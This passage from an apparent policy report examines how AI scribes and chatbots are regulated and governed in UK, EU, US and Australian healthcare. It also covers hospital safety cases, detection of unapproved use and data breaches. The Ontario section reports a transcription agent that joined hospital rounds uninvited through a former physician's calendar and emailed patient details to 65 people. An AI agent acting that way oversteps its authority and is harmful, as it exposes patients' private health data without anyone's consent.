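The exclusion does not cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device functions intended for patients or caregivers. A general chatbot that makes no medical claims does not need the exclusion, because its maker has not offered it for medical decisions.

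### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose, but its classification rules for software are stricter than Britain's. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa or higher, and in Class III if a resulting decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A scribe that suggests treatments would therefore need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale.

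It is less certain whether scribes that only summarise count as medical devices. Bristows reports that the EU has issued no definitive guidance on them, despite long-standing rumours that Norway's regulator had referred an example to the committee on borderline products. The MHRA's guidance does not apply in Northern Ireland, which follows the EU regulation, so a hospital in Belfast cannot assume that a scribe has the same status there as in Liverpool.

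In their Swedish study of shadow AI, Petersson and Holmén (2026) argue that AI tools used for clinical purposes need a conformity assessment under the regulation. Because ChatGPT has not had one, they describe its clinical use as unauthorised at the regulatory level. Their argument gives more weight to the doctor's use than the intended-purpose test does. Under that test, a chatbot with no intended medical purpose may never have needed an assessment. Either way, nobody has assessed it as a device for the task the doctor gives it.

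Device class also affects which rules apply to a product under the EU's AI Act. An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. Its provider then has further duties, including risk management, record-keeping and design for human oversight. This rule does not make a general chatbot high-risk, or a summarising scribe that is not a device.

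The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed these high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage.

### Australia

Australia's rules for scribes closely resemble Britain's. The TGA treats recording, transcribing and summarising as administrative functions, but regulates a scribe that suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations. Several of its examples, including the "insights" feature and the agent that orders tests, use almost the same wording as the MHRA's.

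The two regulators differ slightly on patient records. Both allow a scribe that is not a device to draft a discharge summary from the patient's record, but the TGA adds that the scribe must not decide which parts of the record are relevant. This condition comes close to the Royal College of Physicians' point about inference, and it could be difficult to meet because a useful summary of a long record has to leave things out. Elsewhere, the TGA says that selecting information affects device status only when the software uses the selection to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. It is therefore unclear whether a scribe counts as a device if it selects old test results for a letter but makes no such suggestions.

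Australia's exemption for decision support resembles the American exclusion. To qualify, a scribe may only make recommendations to a health professional, must not replace clinical judgement or analyse information from another medical device, and must show how it generated each recommendation. An exempt scribe does not need an entry on the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, but it is still a medical device, so its supplier must notify the TGA and meet the basic safety and performance requirements.

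The TGA has also checked products already on sale. *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* (Yesil, 2026) reports that eight of the 12 scribes the TGA evaluated had functions that met the definition of a device. None of the suppliers had registered their software as one. Twelve products are a small share of the market, but the result suggests that suppliers' descriptions are a poor guide to what their scribes do.

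In August, Tracey Duffy of the TGA announced that it would move from discussions with suppliers to compliance action. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes her as saying the review found "scope creep" and AI that influenced clinicians' decisions. It also found that suppliers lacked controls for monitoring their products. A supplier with an unregistered device function has to remove it, obtain approval or qualify for the exemption. A clinician can search the register before using a scribe, but an unlisted scribe could be administrative, exempt or unlawful.

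| Product | Great Britain | United States | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe that only summarises for review | Not a device | The decision support guidance is not aimed at this use | No definitive guidance | Not a device |
| Tool that suggests diagnoses to clinicians | Device | Outside the definition if it meets all four conditions | Device, normally Class IIa or higher | Device, but possibly exempt from registration |
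| General chatbot with no medical claims | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device, though a review is planned |

### What device status brings

Once a product counts as a medical device, its manufacturer has to register it, manage its risks and hold evidence that it performs as intended in normal use. The manufacturer must also monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. Because of these duties, a hospital can question the manufacturer and request its documents. The regulator also gains legal powers that it lacks over an administrative tool.

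A device's class determines how much outside review it receives. In Great Britain, the classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. Manufacturers of Class I software largely assess and declare their own compliance. An approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body, must certify products in Class IIa and above.

According to the MHRA, software is normally at least Class IIa if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis or if its maker claims that it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. A scribe whose maker claims that it guides diagnosis could therefore need an outside review that an identical product sold without that claim would not.

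Because Class I is self-declared, registration is weak evidence that a scribe works well. Participants in the MHRA's workshop were concerned that companies could use registration as a mark of quality, and wanted the regulator to explain that it does not guarantee safety. At the time, Tortus had declared its scribe Class I. iatroX's *AI Scribe Regulatory Status Tracker 2026 (Living Reference)* (2026) records that an approved body certified the scribe as Class IIa on 24 June, five weeks before the MHRA published its guidance.

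The end of the Class I requirement removed the legal duties that manufacturers of summarising scribes had as device makers, including monitoring after sale. It did not remove an independent test, because none had existed. Hospitals can write some of the lost duties into a contract, but a doctor who accepts the standard terms of a free trial cannot.

Products built on general-purpose models have particular difficulty meeting the requirements of higher device classes. The MHRA warned in 2023 that a manufacturer may lack the development records for another company's model, which makes it hard to meet the usual software standards, but the regulator did not offer an exemption. A scribe company may therefore have to produce evidence about its whole product while knowing little about how the underlying model was built. A substantial change in what the product does may also require a new assessment.

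## Hospital approval and the clinical safety case

In Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises falls outside medical device law, but an English hospital still has to show that it can use the scribe safely. NHS England applies two clinical safety standards to digital products used in patient care, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 covers the company that makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses it. A scribe for outpatient clinics also has to pass several related checks.

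| Step | Who does it | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | The supplier, under its own clinical safety officer | Knowledge of how the product works and what it is for | A risk management plan, hazard log and safety case for the product |
| DCB0160 | The hospital, under its own clinical safety officer | The supplier's documents and knowledge of local clinics | A hazard log, safety case and monitoring plan for those clinics |
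| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | The hospital, with its information governance staff | What data the product collects, why, where the data goes and how long anyone keeps it | A record of the privacy risks, the legal basis and the protections |
| Digital technology assessment criteria (DTAC) | The supplier fills in the form and the hospital assesses it | Evidence on safety, data protection, security, links to other systems, and ease of use | A completed form for one version of the product |
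| Supplier registry | The supplier applies and an NHS purchasing team checks that nothing is missing | The DTAC form, prices, demonstration videos and evidence of benefit | A place on a national list and a file of evidence for buyers |

### Two safety cases for one scribe

The supplier writes its safety case first. Its staff take each function of the scribe, such as transcribing speech or drafting a letter, and ask what could go wrong and how that could hurt a patient. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists several structured methods for this, including one built on "what if" questions. Staff record each possible source of harm, called a hazard, in a hazard log, along with its effect on patients, the measures against it and a final judgement of the risk. In the safety case, the supplier uses the log and other evidence to argue that the product is safe to release.

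The hospital cannot rely on the supplier's conclusion alone, because some hazards depend on the clinic. Staff can paste a note into the wrong patient's record only if the hospital has not connected the scribe to its record system. A clinic that often works through interpreters faces errors that the supplier may never have tested for. Under DCB0160, the hospital reads the supplier's documents, adds its own hazards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NHS England's requirements for suppliers, *Clinical Safety*, therefore include a hazard log that lets buyers trace each hazard from detection to monitoring, with dates or version numbers for every change.

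Both organisations need a clinical safety officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. The officer runs or oversees the hazard workshops and judges the evidence that each control works. Small organisations struggle to find an officer. SSLMCs calls it unrealistic for every GP practice to appoint its own, and recommends that integrated care boards fund and train a GP to do the job for several practices. It says practitioner-level training costs £475 and places are limited. A board may help with the paperwork, but NHS England still holds the practice responsible for operating the product safely.

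### A hazard-log entry for a dropped allergy

The hypothetical entry below is for an outpatient AI scribe that omits a drug allergy from the note. The last column shows an attempt to complete the same entry for a doctor who pastes a patient's history into a personal chatbot account and asks for a draft discharge letter.

| Field | Approved scribe | Chatbot on a personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Named scribe, with the model and template versions in use | Blank: the hospital does not know which chatbot or version the doctor has |
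| Defined use | Drafting outpatient notes for a clinician to review | Blank: the doctor can ask for anything |
| Hazard | The note omits a drug allergy that the patient reported | The draft letter omits a drug allergy that was in the pasted history |
| Cause | The software mishears the drug's name, or the model leaves the allergy out of its summary | Partly known: the model may leave it out, but no supplier file shows when this tends to happen |
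| Effect | Another clinician prescribes the drug and the patient has a severe reaction | The same |
| Severity | Major | Major |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium, based on the supplier's tests and a local trial | Blank: nobody has an error rate or a count of uses |
| Controls | Clinicians enter allergies directly in the record's allergy list; the template always includes an allergy line; clinicians review each note | The doctor's own reading of the draft |
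| Remaining risk | Major severity, low likelihood; acceptable if the hospital repeats its tests after each model update | Blank: nobody can estimate it |
| Owner | The clinical lead for outpatients | Blank: nobody at the hospital is responsible for the tool |

On NHS England's severity scale for these standards, "major" includes the death of one patient or a permanent, life-changing incapacity. The controls make a missed allergy less likely but do not reduce the severity of the reaction, so the rating stays the same.

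The likelihood is harder to estimate. Suppose the scribe writes 20,000 notes a year and patients report a drug allergy in 1,000 of those consultations. If the scribe omits 2% of the allergies, 20 notes are wrong. If clinicians notice and correct half of these, ten stay wrong. If the record's allergy list already contains eight of the ten missing allergies, two patients a year have an allergy that appears nowhere in the hospital's records. The allergy list covers 80% of the omissions left after review, a larger share than the 50% that clinicians catch. If clinicians noticed only a third of the omissions, about 13 notes would stay wrong, and nearly three patients a year would have an unrecorded allergy.

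All of this depends on the 2% omission rate, which a hospital would struggle to measure alone. If it tested the scribe on 50 consultations in which the patient reported an allergy, it would have a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no omissions. It also needs the results of the supplier's larger tests, which apply only to the version tested.

An error in a note may also affect later care beyond one prescription. In slides published by the US National Academies, a speaker describes "laundered history", in which the next AI summary presents an error from an earlier note as confirmed. A hospital that uses AI both to write notes and to summarise them would need to record that hazard separately.

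When a clinician uses a chatbot through a personal account, the safety officer can describe the possible harm but not how likely it is or who should prevent it. The officer could guess the likelihood, but would have no test or count of uses to support the guess. The hospital could instead log unapproved chatbot use as a general hazard, with a staff policy and an approved alternative as the controls. That entry would have an owner, but the hospital still would not know how often a particular chatbot leaves out an allergy.

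### Data protection, DTAC and the registry

The data protection impact assessment covers personal information. For a scribe, NHS England wants hospitals to establish where the supplier stores recordings and transcripts, how long it keeps them, what the legal basis is and how patients will be told about the recording. A scribe can meet all of these requirements and still leave a patient's allergies out of the note. When a doctor uses a personal account, no such assessment has been done, and removing the patient's name may not make the information anonymous, because a detailed history can identify a person by itself.

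DTAC combines the clinical safety documents with checks on data protection, technical security, interoperability (whether the product can exchange data with other systems), and usability and accessibility. None of the five is a test of the product's output. If a supplier has measured how often its scribe invents or omits information, the result would most naturally appear in the safety documents attached to the form.

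DTAC changed in 2026, unlike the two safety standards. In February NHS England issued a new form with 25% fewer questions, and hospitals had to stop using the old one by 6 April. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the supplier's clinical safety officer no longer has to take NHS Digital's training. The officer still needs suitable training, so a buyer now has more reason to ask what training the officer has had.

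DTAC fits language models badly in two ways. First, manufacturers must keep an up-to-date form for each version of a product, but a scribe company might not treat a change to the underlying model or its instructions as a new version. Second, NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works* excludes software "sold for a general purpose that happens to be used in healthcare settings". Its examples are generic personnel and finance systems, which seldom affect a patient's treatment. That wording also covers an ordinary chatbot, even when a doctor asks it which kidney tablets to stop. A chatbot designed for clinicians would probably be in scope.

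The supplier registry saves each hospital from collecting the same documents. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2026) lists what a company submits, including a signed declaration of what its product can do and a document on the model's accuracy, limits and bias. The company also records a video of up to three minutes for each capability. The purchasing team gives feedback on the videos but otherwise checks only that the application is complete, and it aims to review each application within two weeks. Because the supplier chooses what to film, a video shows that the scribe can do a task, but not how often it fails. Suppliers may submit a case study as evidence of benefit.

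In July NHS England dropped Class I device registration from the registry's list of requirements, but left it in the description at the top of the same notice. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird that covers the July changes, advises suppliers that they will generally need to register their products as devices to be listed.

A short trial still requires all of these steps. NHS England allows an AI scribe pilot to run for up to four months, and the supplier must meet the same requirements as for a full purchase. A free trial that a doctor starts alone has no such limit, because nobody has recorded its start date.

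### Safety standards from 2018

The versions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 in force in December 2026 date from 2018, before hospitals had scribes based on large language models. NHS England held a public consultation on both standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026 but has not yet replaced either.

NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, including AI scribes. The standards were developed around products that a company designed, built and delivered once, whereas developers now release software in small, frequent updates. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory safety requirements and identified AI governance as a critical gap. They also wanted stronger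 monitoring after a product goes into use. Many participants favoured lighter requirements for low-risk products, similar to the risk classes in device law.

In its public consultation, NHS England asked whether guidance on the standards should extend to AI, and whether experienced people who are not registered clinicians should be able to become safety officers. Opening the role to them could ease the shortage of safety officers in general practice, but someone who has never treated a patient might then have to judge whether a missing blood test matters.

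The digital clinical safety standards are weaker in law than they often sound. According to NHS England's account for the review, NHS organisations must "have regard to" the present versions, which generally means that they have to take the standards seriously and need a good reason to depart from them. Baroness Merron (2026) put this less exactly in *Hospitals*, a written answer to a House of Lords question, when she said that all NHS organisations "must comply". Parliament has created a stronger duty to comply, in force since July 2025, and in February 2026 it made it possible to extend that duty to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

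Even a binding standard would need somebody to enforce it. The focus groups consistently found current compliance arrangements insufficient and asked for clearer consequences. Tandem Health (2026) cites a national study of almost 15,000 digital products in use across NHS organisations, only 25% of which had full assurance under both standards. More than 10,000 had no documented assurance, although the organisations presumably knew about most of the products. Tandem sells a scribe and uses the study to argue that practices worry too much about scribes in particular, but the figures are strong evidence against treating the safety case as a reliable barrier.

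### What the July letter asks of boards

NHS England and the MHRA wrote in a joint letter of 29 July 2026 that when a hospital deploys a scribe, its board should check that somebody is accountable for how staff review and use the output, that staff know the tool makes mistakes, and that they know how to report incidents. The board should also consider the risk of automation bias.

The letter asks for a process to review any change in functionality that may alter the product's regulatory status, such as a new button that suggests diagnoses. The two organisations expect such changes, predicting that scribes will go on to create discharge summaries and order medicines or tests.

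A review of regulatory status would miss many harmful updates. If a new model omits allergies twice as often, the scribe's status stays the same because it still only summarises. The letter's advice on contracts is more useful. Contracts should let hospitals monitor performance, manage model updates, audit the supplier's compliance and deal with new risks throughout the term.

The letter leaves the wording of those rights to each hospital. To use them, a hospital would need the supplier to announce a model update in advance, identify the old and new versions, and share its test results. The hospital would also need time to run its own tests, and a way to delay the update or return to the old model if those tests went badly. None of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested supplied a version identifier, so some suppliers would have to start providing one. A large hospital group may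 have enough buying power to insist on these terms, while a small practice will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

The letter also tells NHS organisations to buy scribes that connect to their patient record system, whether or not the scribe is a medical device. This connection reduces copying errors. If the hospital supplies an approved scribe, the connection also makes it more convenient than a free one on a doctor's phone. The letter does not mention scribes that staff use without approval.

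### Committees in American hospitals

The United States has no national equivalent of DCB0160. Many hospitals there rely on a committee, usually including clinicians, IT staff and lawyers, to review AI tools before adopting them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance. They recommend a formal governance structure, protections for patients' data, local checks for risk and bias, monitoring after adoption, staff training and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance was voluntary when they published it, so a hospital could ignore it without risking its accreditation.

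An English hospital has to produce particular documents and name a clinician who is responsible for them. An American hospital committee has more freedom to decide how much evidence a tool needs, and it can approve a type of use as well as a product. It might let doctors ask a chatbot general questions about the medical literature as long as they enter no patient information. The quality of the decision so depends heavily on who sits on the committee and how much time they have.

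The best figures on local testing concern older kinds of AI. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly to predict how inpatients would fare or to identify high-risk outpatients. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested for bias. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey reports higher shares, about 80% for accuracy and 75% for bias. A hospital can check a prediction of readmission against what happened to the patient, but it has no ready-made answer to check a consultation note against. These shares therefore probably overstate how many hospitals could test an AI scribe equally well.

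The speaker whose slides the National Academies published is more pessimistic about the checks. The speaker claims that testing before adoption often relies on the vendor's own data from patients the vendor selected, and that governance committees receive more tools than they can review. The slides include no figures for either claim, though the second is consistent with the complaints about slow approval in Britain and the rest of Europe.

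### Approval starts with a proposal

English safety officers and American committees both assess a product only when somebody brings it to them, so they don't assess a chatbot that a doctor opens on their own initiative during a ward round.

Approval also works better for products than for habits. Suppose half the doctors on a ward ask a chatbot to check their discharge plans, each using a different product and wording the question differently. A safety officer could assess one of these chatbots for one stated task, but the habit has no supplier to provide a DCB0129 file, and it changes whenever a doctor switches apps. The hospital could choose an approved chatbot, define the discharge check as its intended use and write a safety case for that. Doctors might then ask it questions that the safety case does not cover.

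One well-supported reply is that safety duties depend on use rather than purchase, so a hospital still has them for a chatbot it never paid for. DCB0160 covers the "deployment and use" of health IT systems. NHS England applies the standards equally to GP practices that use products from outside its buying catalogue, if those products handle patient data. NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance* brings privately funded products into scope once they are deployed in publicly funded care. Bird & Bird tells suppliers and hospitals that "there is no compliance-free pathway".

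The reply is strongest for a tool that the organisation has in some sense taken on, even without buying it. If the partners in a GP practice all use a free scribe and its notes go into the patient record, it would be hard to argue that the practice has not deployed it. NHS England's examples of products from outside the catalogue, which include subcontracted care, hosted software and companies that scan paper records, also fit this description because in each case the practice has an arrangement with an outside party.

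It is much less clear whether one doctor's private account counts. Under NHS Digital's test, the answer depends on the product's intended use, whether any of its development or deployment is publicly funded, and whether it influences direct patient care in real time or close to it. A chatbot that advises on a patient's discharge that day meets the last condition. But its maker did not build it for the NHS, and the hospital has not funded or deployed it in the ordinary sense. A lawyer could argue either way about whether an employer deploys a tool when its employee uses it. Even if the duty applies, the hospital cannot carry it out for a tool it does not know about.

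NHS England therefore leaves the first step to individual health and care professionals, advising them to check whether their organisation has approved a scribe before using it, and to speak to the relevant people if there is no policy. This advice does little for a doctor who needs help with a patient the same day and knows that approval takes months.

The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, could add some pressure on hospitals to act. Its inspectors may check whether a provider has deployed technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems. A hospital that knows its doctors use a free AI scribe would struggle to explain why it had done none of these things. It can assess the scribe, provide another one or tell the doctors to stop using it. Any of these is easier to defend than leaving the scribe in use unassessed.

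## Finding and managing unapproved use

Hospitals have several methods for detecting AI tools that nobody has submitted for approval. Most of these methods come from cybersecurity and data protection. They are better for tracing where patient data went than for finding out what answers a doctor got from a chatbot.

### What a hospital can detect

| Source | What a hospital can learn | What it misses |
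|---|---|---|
| Network and browser logs | Which AI sites staff opened on hospital computers or Wi-Fi, and when | Phones on mobile data, home computers, and AI features inside approved software |
| Data-loss filters | Attempts to paste or upload text that looks like patient information | Details that the filter does not recognise, and anything on a personal device |
| App and calendar permissions | Which outside apps can read hospital mailboxes, calendars or files | Apps that staff connect to a personal calendar or mailbox |
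| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff ask the hospital to repay | Free tools, and subscriptions that staff pay for themselves |
| Anonymous surveys | Roughly how many people use AI tools, for which tasks and why | Who they are, and which patients' care involved the tools |
| Amnesties | Particular tools and uses, described by the people who know them | Staff who do not trust the promise |
| Chance | One incident, sometimes in great detail | Everything that nobody happened to notice |

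A network log typically records an address, a time and a device. If a doctor opens ChatGPT at 14:10 and signs a discharge letter at 14:25, the timing suggests a connection. The log does not contain the question or the answer, because the browser encrypts both. A hospital can install software on its own computers that captures what staff type, but staff will then trust the hospital somewhat less. Even then, somebody would need the patient's record and the right clinical answer to tell whether the chatbot was wrong. Logs are more useful after somebody has found an error, when an investigator wants to know whether a chatbot contributed to it.

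USA Health, a health system in Alabama, blocks computers it owns from sending what appears to be patient information to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such filters generally look for patterns such as names, dates of birth and record numbers. The doctor in the earlier example left out the patient's name when asking about kidney tablets, so a filter might have let the question through. A hospital learns less from a filter about staff's use of AI for clinical decisions when they remove identifiers more carefully.

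Permissions matter more for AI agents because they can act inside hospital systems under a clinician's login. Bettelheim (2026) reports concern in *Health care's emerging risk* that an agent with broad access could change doctors' orders. Sean Kelly of Imprivata, which sells access controls, suggests credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. An expiry date would also prompt the hospital to check whether it still needs the agent.

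An anonymous survey can ask about tools used on phones, which hospital logs miss when the phones use mobile data, but the hospital cannot follow up a worrying answer. An amnesty lets staff declare, without facing discipline, which tools they use, and the hospital can then ask a ward to demonstrate the chatbot it relies on. However, the hospital cannot promise that a disclosure will have no consequences. If a nurse admits to uploading identifiable records, it may still have to inform the patients and the data protection regulator, and it should explain this before anyone comes forward.

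Several American organisations disclosed uploads of patient information in 2026. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York first learned of its incident on 6 September. 商傳媒 dates the uploads to between 10 and 20 June, at least 11 weeks earlier. 商傳媒 also reports that an employee at a mental health facility in Washington State repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries, uploading patients' names, diagnoses and medication. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients, and a similar incident at a state hospital affected four more.

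Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after one worker uploaded data to an unapproved tool (Diaz, 2026). In California, Loma Linda University Health (2026) announced that a file of patient information had gone to an external AI platform during an approved research study.

These organisations were all disclosing that data had left their control, and at least two of the incidents arose in research rather than patient care. Privacy law requires organisations to disclose many such uploads even if nobody is harmed, but the public has no comparable way to learn of a chatbot's wrong answer that harms nobody. The published cases are therefore poor evidence of whether leaks or bad advice are more common.

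### The meeting assistant in Ontario

An automatic email revealed the Ontario privacy breach. The details come from a letter to the unnamed hospital, reproduced in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

A physician left the hospital in June 2023. Against hospital policy, he had used his personal email address for the invitation to hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. The organiser did not remove him from the invitation when he left, so the meetings stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year.

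In September 2024 a physician who had left the hospital installed Otter.ai, a general transcription tool, on his own device. On 23 September the tool used the link in his calendar to join the hospital's virtual rounds without notice and recorded physicians discussing seven inpatients. The law professor Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the AI agent attended rounds the physician himself had not attended since leaving.

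After the meeting, the tool emailed the 65 people on the invitation a summary and a link to the transcript, which contained patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital found out through this email, and might never have known if the tool had sent its summary only to the account holder.

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and asked all 65 people on the list to delete the email. Of these, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, but he did not respond. On 17 December, 12 weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and wrote to five of the seven patients. The other two had died, so it sent one letter to an estate trustee and placed the other in the patient's record.

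The personal email address and the outdated invitation, both ordinary administrative failures, had let the tool in. The physician's privacy training in 2021 and 2022 had not covered AI. The hospital has since added AI to its training and policies, and its firewall now blocks staff from using Otter.ai and similar tools on site. That block would probably not have prevented this incident, because the tool joined through a former employee's account, not from a hospital computer.

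The commissioner's office recommended a virtual lobby, a control better suited to the incident, in which the host has to admit each participant before anyone discusses patients. It also recommended an audit of how the hospital removes departing staff from its systems, including calendar invitations. It criticised the hospital for leaving the deletion request to the physician and told it to contact Otter.ai itself. In future breaches of this kind, it said, the hospital's privacy office should contact the outside company immediately. The hospital also had to follow up the 12 missing replies, make its policy clearer about personal devices and report its progress by 27 January 2026.

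The letter treats the incident as a privacy breach and does not discuss whether the summary was accurate. Scassa notes that general transcription tools may be worse at medical terms and drug names. A recipient could have acted on such an error in the summary, and deleting the email would not have corrected it.

### NHS England's notification of June 2025

NHS England wrote to doctors about the benefits of AI scribes in April 2025 and set minimum standards. On 9 June, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, issued a priority notification warning that non-compliant products were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to extracts published by Sky News (2025). BusinessCloud reported that staff were often using unapproved scribes on free trials or without formal commissioning. Neither report gives a figure for how many staff were using them.

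HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects* (2025) quotes the instruction to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not meet the standards. Essex LMC's *Due Diligence for Automated Tools*, guidance from a committee that represents local GPs, says that practices also had to stop using non-compliant scribes they already had. The minimum requirements included security testing, a named clinical safety officer and evidence of benefit in the relevant NHS setting.

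An NHS England notification warned that the local trust, the GP practice or the individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant AI scribe. Clinicians reading it could reasonably have feared personal liability, although a notification cannot change the law of negligence and a harmed patient would normally still claim against the hospital. NHS England's current guidance puts more emphasis on the organisation's liability and advises organisations to limit that liability through contracts with suppliers.

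Doctors had also heard a more positive message earlier that year from Wes Streeting, then health secretary. He said he had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were using scribes before their organisations had caught up. He said he was not encouraging this, but took it as a sign that staff wanted the technology. After the notification, David Wrigley of the British Medical Association's GP committee told Sky News that GPs lacked the technical knowledge to check the products and wanted NHS England to do it.

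Practices that tried to comply did not always get help. The notification told them to seek assurance from their integrated care board, but SSLMCs reports that many boards could not yet provide it consistently. Essex LMC says that delays in approving connections to GP record systems left some practices with fewer apparently compliant scribes to choose from than other practices had. NHS England published a national list of suppliers in January 2026, seven months after the order to stop. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reports that the list had 19 companies at the time.

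There is little evidence of how many organisations complied. In November 2025, *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found data protection statements for 88 of the 118 scribes it reviewed, but the suppliers rarely provided supporting evidence. This shows that compliance was hard to verify, but it doesn't show how many clinicians were using the products. In 2026 HSJ reported that scribes were widely used in general practice, and in hospitals under what providers called pilots. A "pilot" could be anything from a supervised four-month trial to open-ended use.

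NHS England dropped its Class I requirement for summarising scribes in July 2026, so some products that broke that rule in 2025 may now meet the standard without having become any safer.

### Patient data in a consumer account

UK law requires an organisation to have a lawful basis for using patient data. NHS England's data protection guidance on approved scribes says that providing care will usually supply one, and that a clinician can rely on implied consent under the duty of confidentiality if the patient knows about the scribe and has a chance to refuse. A patient has no such knowledge or chance to refuse when a doctor later pastes their history into a personal chatbot.

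The guidance also expects the hospital to be the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier to follow the hospital's written instructions. When a doctor opens a personal account, the supplier's consumer terms apply and the hospital has given no instructions. A supplier that decides to use the data for its own purposes, such as training a model, may also become a controller. Patients can ask the hospital for a copy of their information and should normally receive it within a month, but the hospital cannot search a doctor's private chat history to provide it.

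For deletion, too, the organisations relied on the people who had caused the problem. In Washington State, the two institutions told the employees to delete everything they had uploaded to ChatGPT before closing their accounts. In Ontario, the hospital never received confirmation that the physician had asked for deletion.

Privacy law often still applies to data after names are removed. The Weill Cornell uploads contained no patient names, but they included medical record numbers, examination dates and clinical details. Scassa explains that Ontario's law also requires removing anything that could foreseeably identify the patient, alone or combined with other information.

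Data protection law requires personal data to be correct and not misleading, so an allergy invented by a chatbot and entered in a patient's record is a data protection problem as well as a clinical one. Patients can ask the hospital to correct it, but somebody has to notice the error first. This requirement is unlikely to help if a chatbot describes the patient correctly but gives the wrong advice about kidney tablets.

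### Bans and blocks

A ban is quick to introduce and helps staff who did not know that a tool was unapproved, but its scope can be unclear. One provision in the Ontario hospital's revised policy requires staff to use approved tools whenever they enter or discuss confidential information. Another bars unauthorised tools, including ChatGPT, from all hospital work. A doctor who asks ChatGPT a general question about a drug breaks the second provision but not the first.

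Petersson and Holmén argue against relying on prohibition alone, because unapproved tools meet real needs that hospital systems do not. This is a reasonable reading of what Swedish physicians wrote in the survey, but the survey did not test a ban. A ban may also discourage honesty after a mistake, because a doctor who reports that a chatbot contributed to an error would also be admitting to breaking the ban.

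Blocking a chatbot's website keeps clinicians from using it on hospital computers, but not on their own phones. ICT&health reports that Patrick Woodard, the chief information officer of Monument Health, faced objections after restricting access to OpenEvidence. Suppose 200 doctors at a hospital use a chatbot, 120 on hospital computers and 80 only on their phones. If the hospital blocks the site and 90 of the 120 switch to their phones, 170 doctors still use the chatbot, a fall of 15%. The hospital's log would show no users, because it doesn't record use on phones.

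A block can still be worthwhile. It prevents accidental uploads and makes large transfers of records harder, since few people will retype 100 patient histories on a phone. It does much less to prevent bad advice, because a clinician can type a short question on a phone in seconds.

### Approved tools, graded rules and faster review

Hospitals can also provide an approved version of what staff already use. In the United States they can do this with OpenEvidence, through the free integration that Hughes describes. NHS North East London's *AI Scribes for Primary Care* describes a pilot of Heidi's scribe in 42 practices and a compliance checklist for practices that want to adopt a scribe. An approved tool gives the organisation a contract, records of use and a supplier it can ask about model updates. These advantages depend on staff switching to it.

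Rules can also vary with the task and the data. A rule based only on data would protect confidentiality but not protect patients from wrong answers, because a doctor could ask any chatbot which tablets to stop as long as the question identified nobody. A better rule might allow any chatbot for rewording a teaching handout, require an approved tool for patient information, and bar unapproved tools from advising on an individual's treatment, even without identifiers. Staff would still have to decide when looking up a guideline becomes asking for advice about a patient. The hospital could rarely check these decisions, so it would need to give staff examples from real clinics and have someone answer their questions quickly.

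Faster review would reduce the delays that push staff towards their own tools. A hospital could promise an answer within two weeks, and perhaps allow one product for one low-risk task until a fixed date. In England, even a pilot of an AI scribe needs safety and data protection documents, so a fast track cannot remove that requirement. It can shorten the wait before somebody reads a request, or let several practices share one assessment. That takes staff, which the integrated care boards described by SSLMCs seem to have lacked. A rushed approval may also be worse than none if clinicians take it to mean that somebody has tested the tool's answers.

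### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

Giving staff an approved tool could plausibly reduce unapproved use, particularly if they had no approved option before, but the evidence is thin. It comes mainly from surveys about why staff use unapproved tools rather than from measurements of that use before and after a hospital introduced an approved one.

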